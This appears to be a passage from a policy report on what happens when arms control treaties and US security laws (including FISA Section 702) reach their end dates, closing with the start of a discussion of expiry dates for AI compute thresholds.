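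The United States, Britain and France signed a successor treaty on 25 March 1936, nine months before the old limits ended. The deadline did lead to a new treaty, but a much weaker one. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation, told senators that Japan and Italy had not signed and that the treaty did not reduce total tonnage (*Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, 1936). Instead, it limited the size and guns of each ship and required each navy to announce its plans and wait four months before starting a ship. A government could still build as many ships as it could afford.

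An encyclopedia article, *London Naval Treaties*, calls the new treaty "powerless" without Japan, Germany and Italy. That slightly overstates the case, since Britain made similar agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union in 1937. But no agreement covered Japan's navy, which worried Washington most. Japan expected to gain from a lapse, so the other powers had little to threaten it with.

### Seven months between naval treaties

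The successor treaty was supposed to take effect on 1 January 1937, but only if every signatory had ratified it. France ratified on 24 June and Australia and Canada on 29 July, according to UK Parliament's *Treaty between His Majesty in respect of the United Kingdom*, and the treaty took effect on that last date. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* includes a protocol in which the signatories promised to tell one another about new ships if the treaty was delayed. That promise ran only until 1 July 1937, four weeks before the treaty took effect.

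The London treaty stopped nearly all new battleship construction from 1931 to 1936. Britain laid the keels of two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it could. Both ships kept to the size and gun limits of the next treaty, which had not yet taken effect, so the gap between treaties seems to have done no harm among the three signatories of the new one.

Japan began planning the Yamato class, the largest battleships ever built, in 1934, two years before the treaty limits expired, and started building the first in November 1937. The ship displaced more than 60,000 tons, against a limit of 35,000 in both the Washington treaty and its successor. The London treaty also allowed some preparation. Japan could start 19,200 tons of submarines ahead of schedule if it finished no more than 12,000 tons of them before the treaty ended. Critics of the Iran nuclear deal feared the same pattern, in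 which a country prepares legally while limits are in force and legally exceeds them after they expire.

The end of Japan's reporting duties then helped loosen the new treaty's limits. Article 25 let the parties exceed them if an outside power authorised, built or acquired an oversized ship. In March 1938 the United States wanted to use this clause, but Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of such a ship. He relied mainly on Japan's refusal to say what it was building. The French government could not establish what Japan was doing either, according to a telegram published by the U.S. State Department. On 30 June the three governments signed a protocol that raised the limit for battleships to 45,000 tons.

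Their suspicion was correct, but they loosened their own limits before they could prove it. The 1936 treaty expired at the end of 1942, during the Second World War, and the conference planned for 1941 never met.

### The submarine rules that outlasted the limits

One part of the London treaty had no end date. Article 22 forbade submarines from sinking a merchant ship without first putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if land or another ship was near enough for the sea conditions. Article 23 kept these rules in force "without limit of time" because, according to the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, they restated existing international law.

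As an extra precaution to keep the submarine warfare rules in force, the parties confirmed them in a separate document, signed on 6 November 1936, eight weeks before the rest of the treaty ended (*Submarine and Place of Safety*, a law journal note). Other countries could join, and a British minister told parliament that 37 had done so by July 1938 (Hansard, 1938). The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade still lists the rules as in force in its *Proces-Verbale relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare*.

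The submarine rules had little effect on the war. Germany had accepted them in 1936, but its submarines sank merchant ships without warning. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan on the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Nuremberg tribunal found in 1946 that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rules, but it did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because Britain and the United States had waged submarine warfare in similar ways. The survival clause had still preserved a legal standard for judging conduct.

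### SALT and nine years of informal restraint

The SALT I Interim Agreement froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers on land and in submarines. It let both sides modernise their missiles within certain dimensions (Atomic Archive, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*), and it did not limit warheads. Article VIII limited the agreement to five years, or less if a more complete one replaced it sooner (San Diego State University, *1972 SALT I*, 1972). Article VII obliged both sides to keep negotiating.

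The United States and the Soviet Union kept negotiating SALT II as the SALT I Interim Agreement neared its expiry on 3 October 1977. A joint draft in the Ford Library describes the expiry as still to come, so the negotiators had a shared text before the deadline, but they did not finish the treaty in time. In late September 1977, each government separately made a legally non-binding statement that it would do nothing inconsistent with the expiring agreement while the talks continued, provided that the other did the same.

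President Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II in June 1979, twenty months after the lapse. Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December. The treaty never entered into force, but both sides said they would respect its limits. President Reagan, who had campaigned against SALT II, continued this policy for more than five years. In 1985 he chose to dismantle an older missile submarine so that a new one would not take the United States over a limit.

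SALT II was due to expire on 31 December 1985. The treaty had never entered into force, so the date had no legal effect, but it weakened the case for observing the limits. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits, citing Soviet violations. In November the United States exceeded one of those limits by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles. The next binding limits on long-range arms took effect with START I in December 1994.

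Informal restraint lasted nearly twice as long as the five-year Interim Agreement it first replaced. One likely reason is that the agreement needed no inspectors. Each side checked the other with satellites, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed the same day in 1972, remained in force. That treaty banned interference with the satellites that monitored it and had set up the commission where the two governments discussed compliance with both agreements. After New START ended, the United States and Russia had neither a treaty ban on interference nor a working commission.

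Negotiations also continued for much of the period, so each side could lose a possible treaty by building too much. This does not explain all of the restraint, because the SALT policy stayed in place even when talks on long-range arms stopped for more than a year from the end of 1983.

SALT II also specified what would happen when one of its rules expired. A protocol to the treaty would have imposed a contested ban on deploying mobile missile launchers until the end of 1981. According to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, those launchers would then have fallen under the main treaty's limits unless the parties agreed otherwise. SALT II never entered into force, so this arrangement was never tested.

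### START I and fourteen months without inspectors

START I required the United States and the Soviet Union to reduce their long-range nuclear forces and accept far more intrusive inspections than under SALT. The treaty text, which the human rights organisation Equipo Nizkor reproduces, gave them seven years to meet the limits. Article XVII set the treaty to expire after fifteen years, on 5 December 2009, unless all the parties agreed to extend it, which they could do for five years at a time. They had to meet at least a year before the expiry date to consider an extension.

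The United States and Russia decided not to extend START. Russia wanted to drop several provisions, including the one that kept American monitors permanently outside its missile plant at Votkinsk, and the Obama administration also preferred a simpler treaty. Obama and Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, opened negotiations in April 2009, eight months before START was due to expire. On 4 December they issued a joint statement promising to work together "in the spirit of" START after it expired and to bring a new treaty into force as soon as possible. The American monitors left Votkinsk.

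The US and Russian presidents signed New START on 8 April 2010, four months after START I expired. Ratification by the two legislatures took another ten months, which was most of the gap between the treaties. New START took effect on 5 February 2011, and inspections resumed that April, sixteen months after they had stopped. Supporters in the Senate cited the absence of inspectors as a reason to approve the treaty quickly.

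There is no sign that either side used the gap to build up. Both had far fewer weapons than START I allowed, and the Moscow Treaty of 2002 still required each to have no more than 2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012. When data exchanges resumed in February 2011, Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads, already below New START's limit of 1,550.

New START, which replaced START I, is the best example for people who think that end dates lead to new agreements. START I's end date gave both presidents a reason to begin negotiating at once, and Russia got rid of terms it disliked, including the monitors at Votkinsk. But the conditions were unusually good. Neither side wanted more deployed weapons than the new treaty would allow, both presidents wanted better relations, and no third country's consent was needed. The U.S. president had also taken office less than a year before the deadline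 and wanted an early success in arms control.

### The conference that could not end the treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons and commits the five that had them when it was written to pursue disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed a treaty of unlimited duration, but Italy and other states without nuclear weapons objected to giving up the option forever. Under the compromise in Article X, a conference would meet 25 years after the treaty took effect, where a majority of the parties would decide whether it should continue indefinitely or "for an additional fixed period or periods".

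The 1995 conference could not choose to end the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty immediately. On the usual reading, the treaty would also have stayed in force if the conference had started late or failed to agree, because Article X gave no date on which it stopped. The treaty's first 25 years ended on 5 March 1995 and the conference did not open until 17 April, but nobody suggested that the treaty had lapsed during those six weeks.

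The 1995 conference on extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave dissatisfied states some leverage. Canada gathered more than a hundred sponsors for an indefinite extension, a majority of the roughly 180 parties. Indonesia and ten other states proposed successive 25-year terms. Supporters of an indefinite extension could have won a vote, but they wanted a result that nearly everyone would accept. On 11 May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In return, the parties agreed to stricter reviews every five years, a set of disarmament goals that included a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

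Governments finished negotiating the nuclear test ban in 1996, but it has still not entered into force, and the Middle East still has no zone free of nuclear weapons. Many states without nuclear weapons have since complained that the nuclear powers got a permanent Non-Proliferation Treaty in exchange for promises they did not keep. If the 1995 conference had chosen renewable 25-year terms, those states could have reconsidered the extension in 2020. They would also have been less sure that their neighbours would stay free of nuclear weapons, which was one reason many of them supported an indefinite extension.

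The NPT differs from START I and New START in that most of its members benefited from keeping it in force and none could block an extension alone. New START's negotiators could not have relied on a majority vote to extend their treaty, because such a vote would be meaningless between two rival powers.

### Treaties with no end date

The ABM Treaty had no end date but let either country leave on six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 because he wanted missile defences the treaty prohibited, and the treaty ended in June 2002. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The United States, which had accused Russia since 2014 of testing a banned missile, gave notice in February 2019 and left on 2 August, after the required six months. Sixteen days later it tested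 a land-based cruise missile with a range the treaty had prohibited.

The ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty, which had no end dates, lasted almost thirty years and just over thirty-one years respectively. Neither has a successor. START I and New START, the two treaties with both end dates and inspections, each lasted fifteen years. Omitting an end date seems to have helped the treaties last longer, but it did not stop a government from withdrawing once it had decided to.

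The INF Treaty also set an end date for its inspections, which stopped in 2001 after thirteen years, while the ban on the missiles continued. The disputed Russian tests began later that decade. Inspectors might not have caught them, since their rights covered mainly places connected with the older missiles. Still, the United States and Russia argued about the new missile for years without any treaty right to inspect it.

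Comparing only these two treaties with those that had end dates is unfair to permanent treaties, since these two were chosen because they failed. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also has no end date and is still in force.

### The evidence from investment treaties

Arms control treaties are too few for statistics, but thousands of other treaties each commit two states to protecting each other's investors. Most of these investment treaties have a first term of ten or fifteen years. About 80 per cent then continue indefinitely, and either side can leave at any time after giving notice, according to *International Investment Policymaking in Transition*, a 2013 paper by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. Most of the rest renew for another fixed term unless a party objects in time.

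UNCTAD estimated that by the end of 2013 more than 1,300 investment treaties would have passed their first term and be open to termination at any time, and that at least 350 more would reach that point between 2014 and 2018. These figures are approximate because UNCTAD could not find every treaty's text and extrapolated to the rest from a sample of more than 300. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (Thompson, Broude and Haftel, 2019) reported that by 2019 only about 300 of more than 3,000 investment agreements had been renegotiated or terminated, so most first terms evidently end without either government doing anything.

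An approaching deadline prompts some governments to leave a treaty. In September 2012 South Africa told Belgium and Luxembourg that it would not renew an investment treaty due to expire the following March. It also planned to end its treaties with other European countries, and most of those treaties would otherwise have renewed automatically for ten years or more. UNCTAD notes that a government can also give notice of termination to bring the other side back to negotiations.

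Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When do states renegotiate investment agreements?*, studied what makes governments revise these treaties. They followed 2,043 treaties, the earliest in force from 1962, year by year until each was revised or until 2010. They found 177 renegotiations, about 60 per cent of them complete replacements. They used survival analysis, which estimates how the chance of an event changes over time, and two other statistical models.

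The strongest new finding was that governments seem more likely to renegotiate investment treaties when they have faced claims themselves. These treaties usually let a foreign company bring a claim against a government before an international tribunal. Haftel and Thompson predicted that about 15 per cent of treaties would be renegotiated within thirty years if neither government had faced such claims, and about 25 per cent if they had faced at least three in the previous three years. Claims against other countries made no clear difference.

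The study did not estimate the effect of an expiring term. Almost every treaty in the data had one, so there were too few permanent treaties for a good comparison. Haftel and Thompson repeated the analysis without each treaty's first nine years, and the results hardly changed. About a quarter of renegotiations took place in those years, before most first terms ended. Older treaties were more likely to be renegotiated, but that may only mean that governments had more time to discover the treaties' faults.

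Arms control negotiators should be careful with these figures because investment treaties carry different risks. If an investment treaty continues by default, a dissatisfied government can still leave later. If it ends, a survival clause usually protects existing investments for another ten years or more, and neither side has to worry that the other will quickly start building something dangerous.

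### What a handful of cases can show

Looking only at treaties that reached their end dates makes deadlines appear worse than they are, because it leaves out treaties that their parties replaced early. The Moscow Treaty, for example, was due to run until the end of 2012, but New START replaced it almost two years earlier. Five sets of binding limits on naval or long-range nuclear arms had end dates, counting the two naval treaties as one case and excluding the 1936 naval treaty, which the war cut short. Of the five, only the Moscow Treaty was replaced in time, and even then the negotiators' main purpose was to replace START I.

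If these five cases were a random sample, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance that such limits are replaced on time would run from below 1 per cent to about 72 per cent. That range is wide enough to be consistent with either strong confidence in deadlines or strong distrust of them. The cases are also not a random sample, and four of them are agreements between Washington and Moscow.

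Governments tend to choose end dates when they already expect trouble. Koremenos found that states prefer limited terms when they are uncertain how an agreement will turn out. If treaties with end dates then run into difficulty, that uncertainty may be the cause, and the end date may have had little effect.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is the pair of agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 26 May 1972, which took effect together. The limits on missile defences had no end date and lasted almost thirty years, while the limits on missiles expired after five. The comparison is imperfect because the two governments had settled what they wanted on defences but had not finished negotiating about missiles, which is why they called the missile agreement "interim". Similarly, the parties to the London Naval Treaty made its submarine rules permanent because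 they regarded them as existing law, and put an end date on the tonnage limits, which Japan already resented.

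## National security laws that lapsed: what stopped and what carried on

New START's legal limits and remaining monitoring rights stopped on the day the treaty ended. American security laws often end more gradually. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lapsed on 12 June 2026, but intelligence agencies were still collecting communications under it nearly six months later.

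### A power that runs on yearly orders

Section 702 let intelligence agencies require American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners outside the United States. The agencies did not need a court order for each target, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. Instead, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submitted a certification to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, setting out how the agencies would choose targets, handle information about Americans and search what they had collected. If the court approved it, the agencies could collect under it for up to a year by sending each company a directive, a binding order to help.

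The Section 702 programme had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the community site anoni.net. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a government watchdog, found that almost two-thirds of the President's Daily Brief contained Section 702 information that year, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026). The agencies could have learned some of that information in other ways without Section 702.

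Americans who write to a target have their messages collected too, and the FBI can search those messages without a warrant. Members of both parties have wanted to change this for almost two decades. The previous end date, in April 2024, did lead to some reform. When Congress renewed the power, it wrote the FBI's approval procedures for these searches into law. The FBI made 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. But The Volokh Conspiracy puts the 2023 figure at about 57,000, so more than half of the drop came before the 2024 law.

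### How Congress missed the date

The 2024 renewal set an end date of 20 April 2026. That month, Republican defections in the House blocked both a five-year extension and an 18-month one. On 17 April Congress passed a stopgap extension to 30 April, as Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reported.

On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew the power for three years. According to KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026), the bill required FBI agents to get a lawyer's approval, but not a warrant, before searching for an American's information, and created prison terms of up to five years for misuse. To win over reluctant Republicans, the House speaker, Mike Johnson, attached an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency, which the Senate's Republican leader had repeatedly said he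 would not accept. Congress passed a second stopgap extending the power to 12 June, and on 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the House bill.

By then a new dispute had begun over President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance regulator, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats feared that Pulte would use the intelligence agencies against Trump's opponents. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told CNN that the parties had been "on the cusp" of an extension until Trump chose Pulte (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus, 2026, *FISA*).

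On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 198 votes to 218. Nineteen Republicans voted against it and only seven Democrats voted for it, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). Both houses then left Washington. Section 702 lapsed for the first time at the end of 12 June, when its repeal took effect automatically.

Some opponents wanted a warrant requirement and others wanted a different intelligence director. Most were not trying to end the programme, but together they had enough votes to block an extension. An end date on a surveillance law can remove a protection along with the power. The repeal went beyond the disputed programme and covered all of FISA's Title VII, including Section 704, which had required a court order before the government targeted an American abroad. Before 2008 the attorney general's approval was enough, and that older practice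 now seems to be the fallback.

### What the run-off clause preserves

Collection continued because of a run-off clause in the *FISA Amendments Act of 2008*, the law that created Section 702. The clause keeps any "order, authorization, or directive" issued under Title VII in effect until its own expiry date. Title VII continues to apply to these orders until they expire or any litigation about them ends in a final judgment, whichever is later. The clause also preserves companies' protection from lawsuits and their right to challenge a directive in court.

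The surveillance court had approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. They have nine months of extra time because the approval came only 34 days before the original end date. If the last approval had dated from July 2025, the extra time would have ended a month after the repeal. An agency that works under yearly orders can therefore gain almost a full year by renewing them shortly before its legal authority ends.

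During this run-off, the agencies can presumably add new foreign targets as well as complete old cases, because a certification sets out procedures and does not list the people they may target.

When the certifications expire, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target under Title I of FISA, the older part of the law. Each application must identify or describe the target and give sworn facts supporting the government's belief that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The court must then find probable cause. To cover every 2025 target this way, officials would have to file about 958 applications a day, and many targets would probably not meet the legal test. The attorney general can approve some surveillance without a court order, but mainly of communications channels that only foreign powers use.

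On 6 June Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies identify the targets they might lose and other ways of collecting intelligence on them. They also wanted the agencies to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order could face a legal challenge, so it is uncertain which rules will apply in practice after March 2027.

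### The warning that collection would "go dark"

Before the lapse, supporters of an unchanged renewal warned that collection would stop. As the House left Washington ahead of the deadline, Johnson said he prayed there would be no serious calamity in the next few weeks. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican congressman and former FBI agent, said the expected lapse made Americans "1000%" less safe.

The more specific fear was that companies would stop cooperating. Some carriers had said in April that they might leave the programme if the law expired, because they could be sued for handing over customers' data. If a large provider refused, it could cut off data on many targets at once, even if it later lost in court.

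The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group that wants a warrant requirement, pointed out in *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) that companies are still protected from lawsuits for obeying any directive issued before the lapse, and face fines of $250,000 a day or more for disobeying one. So a company would take on legal risk by refusing and almost none by cooperating.

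In Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, said the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could have reduced to zero. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center replied that the surveillance court has 30 days to decide a provider's challenge and would probably need less. Her answer reduces Gerstell's worry but doesn't remove it, because even a month without one provider's data might matter to an analyst following a plot.

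In November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told a congressional hearing that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications the agencies collected. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* cites a 20 November report in The Intercept for this. Clayton was arguing for renewal and had every reason to mention a large fall, which makes his statement more credible. However, he was describing only the number of communications, and a small loss could still include important ones. He also said Congress should act soon so that companies would not refuse to comply, which suggests he saw refusal mainly as a future danger.

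### Yahoo and the Protect America Act

Roll Call wrote in July 2026 that nobody had yet tested in court the theory that the Section 702 programme could continue without a renewed law. That is true of Section 702's own clause, but the surveillance court had already ruled on a similar clause.

The Protect America Act of August 2007 was the predecessor of Section 702. Congress extended it once, by about two weeks, and let it lapse on 16 February 2008. Its run-off clause kept existing authorisations and directives in effect until they expired. Yahoo refused to obey a directive, and the court had to decide whether it could still enforce one issued under a lapsed law.

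The court decided that it could. It ruled on 25 April 2008, ten weeks after the lapse, according to emptywheel's *Yes, the Government Does Spy Under Grandfathered Approvals* (2014), a post on a blog critical of the surveillance programmes. A higher court upheld the decision but did not address whether the lower court had kept its jurisdiction after the lapse. The precedent is useful to the government but a little less secure than the Brennan Center's phrase "tested and resolved" implies. The dispute began in late 2007 and took months to settle, which supports officials' concerns about delay. Congress has since added the 30-day limit that Goitein cited.

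The court allowed changes to the programme as well as the completion of old orders. On 3 March 2008, more than two weeks after the Protect America Act ended, the government submitted new procedures for the FBI and the National Security Agency. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly approved them in June, treating them as changes to certifications that were still in force. Emptywheel objects that the government was modifying its programme under a law that had expired. A run-off clause can evidently let a government change a programme as well as continue it, if a court reads the clause generously.

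Congress replaced the Protect America Act on 10 July 2008, nearly five months after it lapsed. It also rewrote the old law's rules for what continued after expiry, and backdated the changes to August 2007. The new rules protected companies, preserved the court's jurisdiction, and required reports to Congress to continue until the attorney general certified that collection under the old law had ended. By contrast, reporting to Congress on New START stopped when the treaty ended.

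### A deadline that moved to March 2027

The run-off clause let collection continue, which weakened the deadline. Roll Call reported in July that members of Congress were in no hurry to renew the power they had called essential a month earlier, and attributed this partly to the continued collection. Republican congressman Derrick Van Orden described the programme as "sort of dark, it's not really dark".

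Some of the delay had other causes. On 17 June Trump said he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his elections bill. Democrats in Congress had said they could support a renewal once there was a permanent intelligence director, but their leaders were still unwilling to support one after Clayton's confirmation hearing. The Senate confirmed Clayton on 28 July, but no renewal followed. If collection had stopped on 12 June, both Trump and the Democrats would have found it much harder to hold out for their other demands.

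The extra months also meant that an election took place after the lapse but before any real loss of intelligence. Democrats won control of both houses in the November midterms, and Himes, who is due to become chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, now wants a renewal before the new Congress meets. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported that Himes expects "a very different 702" if the decision waits until early 2027. Gersen argues for temporary law because it gives a later majority a say, and the new majority may have one here because the old power continued past its end date.

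As reformers see it, the run-off clause lets a member who wants a warrant requirement vote against an unchanged renewal and keep negotiating, without taking the blame for cutting off intelligence. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator who has sought these reforms for years, told The Intercept that he had never felt so close to achieving them (Sledge 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

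Delay also hurts the reformers, because the searches they object to continue under the old rules and even the House bill's modest safeguards have not taken effect. In March the surveillance court criticised search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approvals and records, though it still authorised another year of collection. Two Democratic senators complained in October that the government had missed the 13 September legal deadline for publishing that ruling, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Congress may therefore have to decide on the power without a public account of the problems the court found.

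Intelligence officials put more weight on the legal uncertainty and the approaching end of the certifications. Clayton, the attorney general and the CIA director told congressional leaders that any delay would endanger American lives at home and troops abroad. Senator John Cornyn and the national security scholar Adam Klein argued that if Congress waited for its new members, officials might not have time to get new court orders before March.

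Goitein disputes this and argues that the old certifications stay in force from the moment the government applies for new ones until the court decides. Her reading would solve the timing problem if Congress restores Section 702 by early March. If it doesn't, the Congressional Research Service expects programmatic collection to end with the current approval, and the government would have to persuade the court to accept an application under a repealed law. The 2008 rulings leave some room for that argument, but approving new procedures for an existing certification is a smaller step than approving another year of collection.

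The clause favors whichever side expects to be stronger when the run-off ends. In 2026 this was the reformers, at least after the midterms. If the election had gone the other way, the agencies' supporters might have been happy to wait. Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* argues that nothing forces a vote before March and an early renewal would give away the bargaining power a new majority is about to gain.

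By early December 2026 Congress had not renewed the power. Senator Mike Rounds had described a plan to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, as Congress did with a short extension in 2023. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said a renewal could pass that year only as part of a larger bill. Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, doubted it could pass at all. Twenty-seven advocacy groups asked congressional leaders to keep it out of the defence bill, where a member could reject it only by voting against the whole bill. In late October neither house's version of the defence bill contained a renewal. Negotiators were still working on the final text in early December, and party leaders were considering merging the defence bill with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli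 Military Integration From NDAA*.

### Section 215 and investigations that never close

Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, which let the government obtain business records, lapsed on 15 March 2020. Congress had narrowed the power in 2015. The House and Senate passed different versions of a renewal that spring, but Trump threatened a veto, House leaders dropped the final vote, and Congress did not restore the power.

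New investigations fall back on the older law, which covers the records of only four kinds of business. A run-off clause keeps Section 215 in force for any particular foreign intelligence investigation that began before the end date, and for any offence that began or occurred before then. Such an investigation may have no known final day, unlike an order issued under Section 702.

The same wording applied to the 2015 deadline. In 2014 Michael Davidson, formerly the top staff lawyer on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the court could go on issuing new orders for an old counterterrorism investigation indefinitely, as long as the investigation stayed open. The FBI runs broad investigations of whole organisations, which can stay open for many years. Davidson thought the continued orders were intended, since nobody had wanted an end date to change an investigation overnight.

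The loss from the lapse of Section 215 should grow slowly, because on the first day almost every important case belongs to an investigation that began before the lapse. As years pass, agents meet new groups that no earlier investigation covers, and must use the narrower law, a grand jury subpoena or another power. This may be why Congress could leave the matter unresolved. Legislators who wait for visible harm before acting may never see any, even if the cumulative loss becomes large.

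Emptywheel argued in 2014 that the phone companies' willingness to cooperate limited bulk collection more than the law did, and that the government was struggling to make Verizon cooperate fully. If that was right, a generous run-off clause would not have been enough to keep the programme working. This argument is the best support for officials who doubt that every company will comply with Section 702 directives until March 2027, although those directives are backed by fines and a court ruling.

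### Cyber threat sharing: a clause that looked backward

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies that voluntarily shared signs of hacking, such as the address of a malicious server, with one another or with the government. It gave the government no power to demand information. A company that followed the act's rules, which included removing unrelated personal information, could not be sued for sharing and did not risk breaking competition law. The act lapsed on 30 September 2025, at the start of a government shutdown.

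The cybersecurity act still protected companies from lawsuits over information they had shared before the end date, but it did nothing for a company that discovered an attack on 1 October. Under Section 702, one directive covers a long series of disclosures, so a clause that keeps the directive in force keeps the information coming. The cybersecurity act had no such order to continue. Companies decided on each disclosure separately, and protection for past disclosures gave them no reason to make new ones.

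After the act lapsed, companies could still legally share a good deal of technical information, but their lawyers had to consider privacy, contract and competition rules that the act had let them set aside. A cautious company might have stopped sharing until Congress acted, while one with a long-standing arrangement might have continued and hoped for retroactive protection.

Industry groups predicted a sharp drop in sharing. Testing this would require counts of what companies shared before and after the lapse, including information that never reached the government. Even reports to the government are hard to interpret because of the shutdown. The federal cybersecurity agency had sent much of its staff home, so companies might have reported less in October 2025 even if the act had still been in force.

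A funding law enacted on 12 November 2025 ended the six-week gap and extended the act to 30 January 2026. Another, in early February, extended it to 30 September 2026. Congress revived the act without settling the argument over its terms. Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the Senate committee responsible, had opposed a simple renewal, but a senator who objects to one law has little chance of stopping a bill that reopens the government.

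### Export controls under a permanent emergency

The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the government control exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. It had an end date, and Congress repeatedly failed to agree on a replacement. After some shorter lapses, the act was out of force from August 1994 to November 2000 and again from August 2001 to August 2018.

Presidents kept the controls in place throughout by using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president regulate foreign commerce after declaring a national emergency over an unusual threat from abroad. On 17 August 2001, three days before the export law ended, President George W. Bush declared such an emergency and ordered the existing regulations to continue. He and his successors renewed the emergency every year, so exporters still had to apply for licences under much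 the same rules.

The emergency law was a weaker substitute in some respects. Its maximum fines were lower until Congress raised them in 2007, so for several years a violation was a smaller business risk. The Commerce Department's enforcement agents lost the police powers that the export law had given them and had to work as specially deputised US marshals. A newspaper publisher and a research group also sued for export licence records, arguing that the rule keeping them confidential had lapsed. The government won both cases on appeal, in 2001 and 2003, but it had to defend a rule that had previously been taken for granted.

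Congress passed a permanent replacement in August 2018, almost seventeen years after the last lapse began. It was part of that year's defence law, and by then many members were worried about China's access to American technology. The emergency powers had prevented a sudden loss of control over sensitive exports, but they had also removed most of the pressure to write a new law, because a Congress that could not agree on better terms could leave the matter to the president.

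This fallback existed because an unrelated law already gave the president broad power over foreign trade. A similar fallback would not have helped after the cybersecurity act lapsed, because a president cannot protect one company from another's lawsuit by ordering that information sharing continue. The executive order that Cotton and Grassley wanted would be a similar substitute for Section 702, but Congress wrote FISA in 1978 largely to limit surveillance conducted on the president's authority alone.

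The five laws left very different rules behind them:

| Law | Length of lapse | Fallback | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Administration Act | August 1994 to November 2000; August 2001 to August 2018 | Emergency powers, renewed each year | Controls continued; maximum fines were lower until 2007 |
| Protect America Act | 16 February to 10 July 2008 | Existing directives, then older FISA rules | Court enforced an old directive against Yahoo; loss of intelligence unclear |
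| Section 215 | Since 15 March 2020 | Full power for older investigations; records of four kinds of business for new ones | Unclear |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Six weeks from 30 September 2025 | Ordinary law, without the special protection from lawsuits | Unclear, partly because of the government shutdown |
| Section 702 | Since 12 June 2026 | Existing certifications until 17 March 2027, then individual court orders | No substantial fall in communications collected by November 2026, according to Clayton |

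## What a lapse would mean for an AI compute threshold

No government appears to have let a compute threshold run to an end date. The best-known threshold to have ended was in President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which made companies report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) calls the order the "first living example" of such a rule. President Trump revoked it on taking office in January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued, and needed neither a vote in Congress nor a deadline to do so.

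State legislators then reused the number. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar threshold, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Arguments about giving such a threshold an expiry date have to rely on arithmetic and analogies with other rules.

### How quickly the number goes stale

Each year, developers use more computation in their largest training runs and need less of it to achieve any given result. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computation used in the largest language-model runs has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6.

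Estimates of the gain in efficiency are much less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, based on a 2024 study. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, uses a figure of 3 times a year in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

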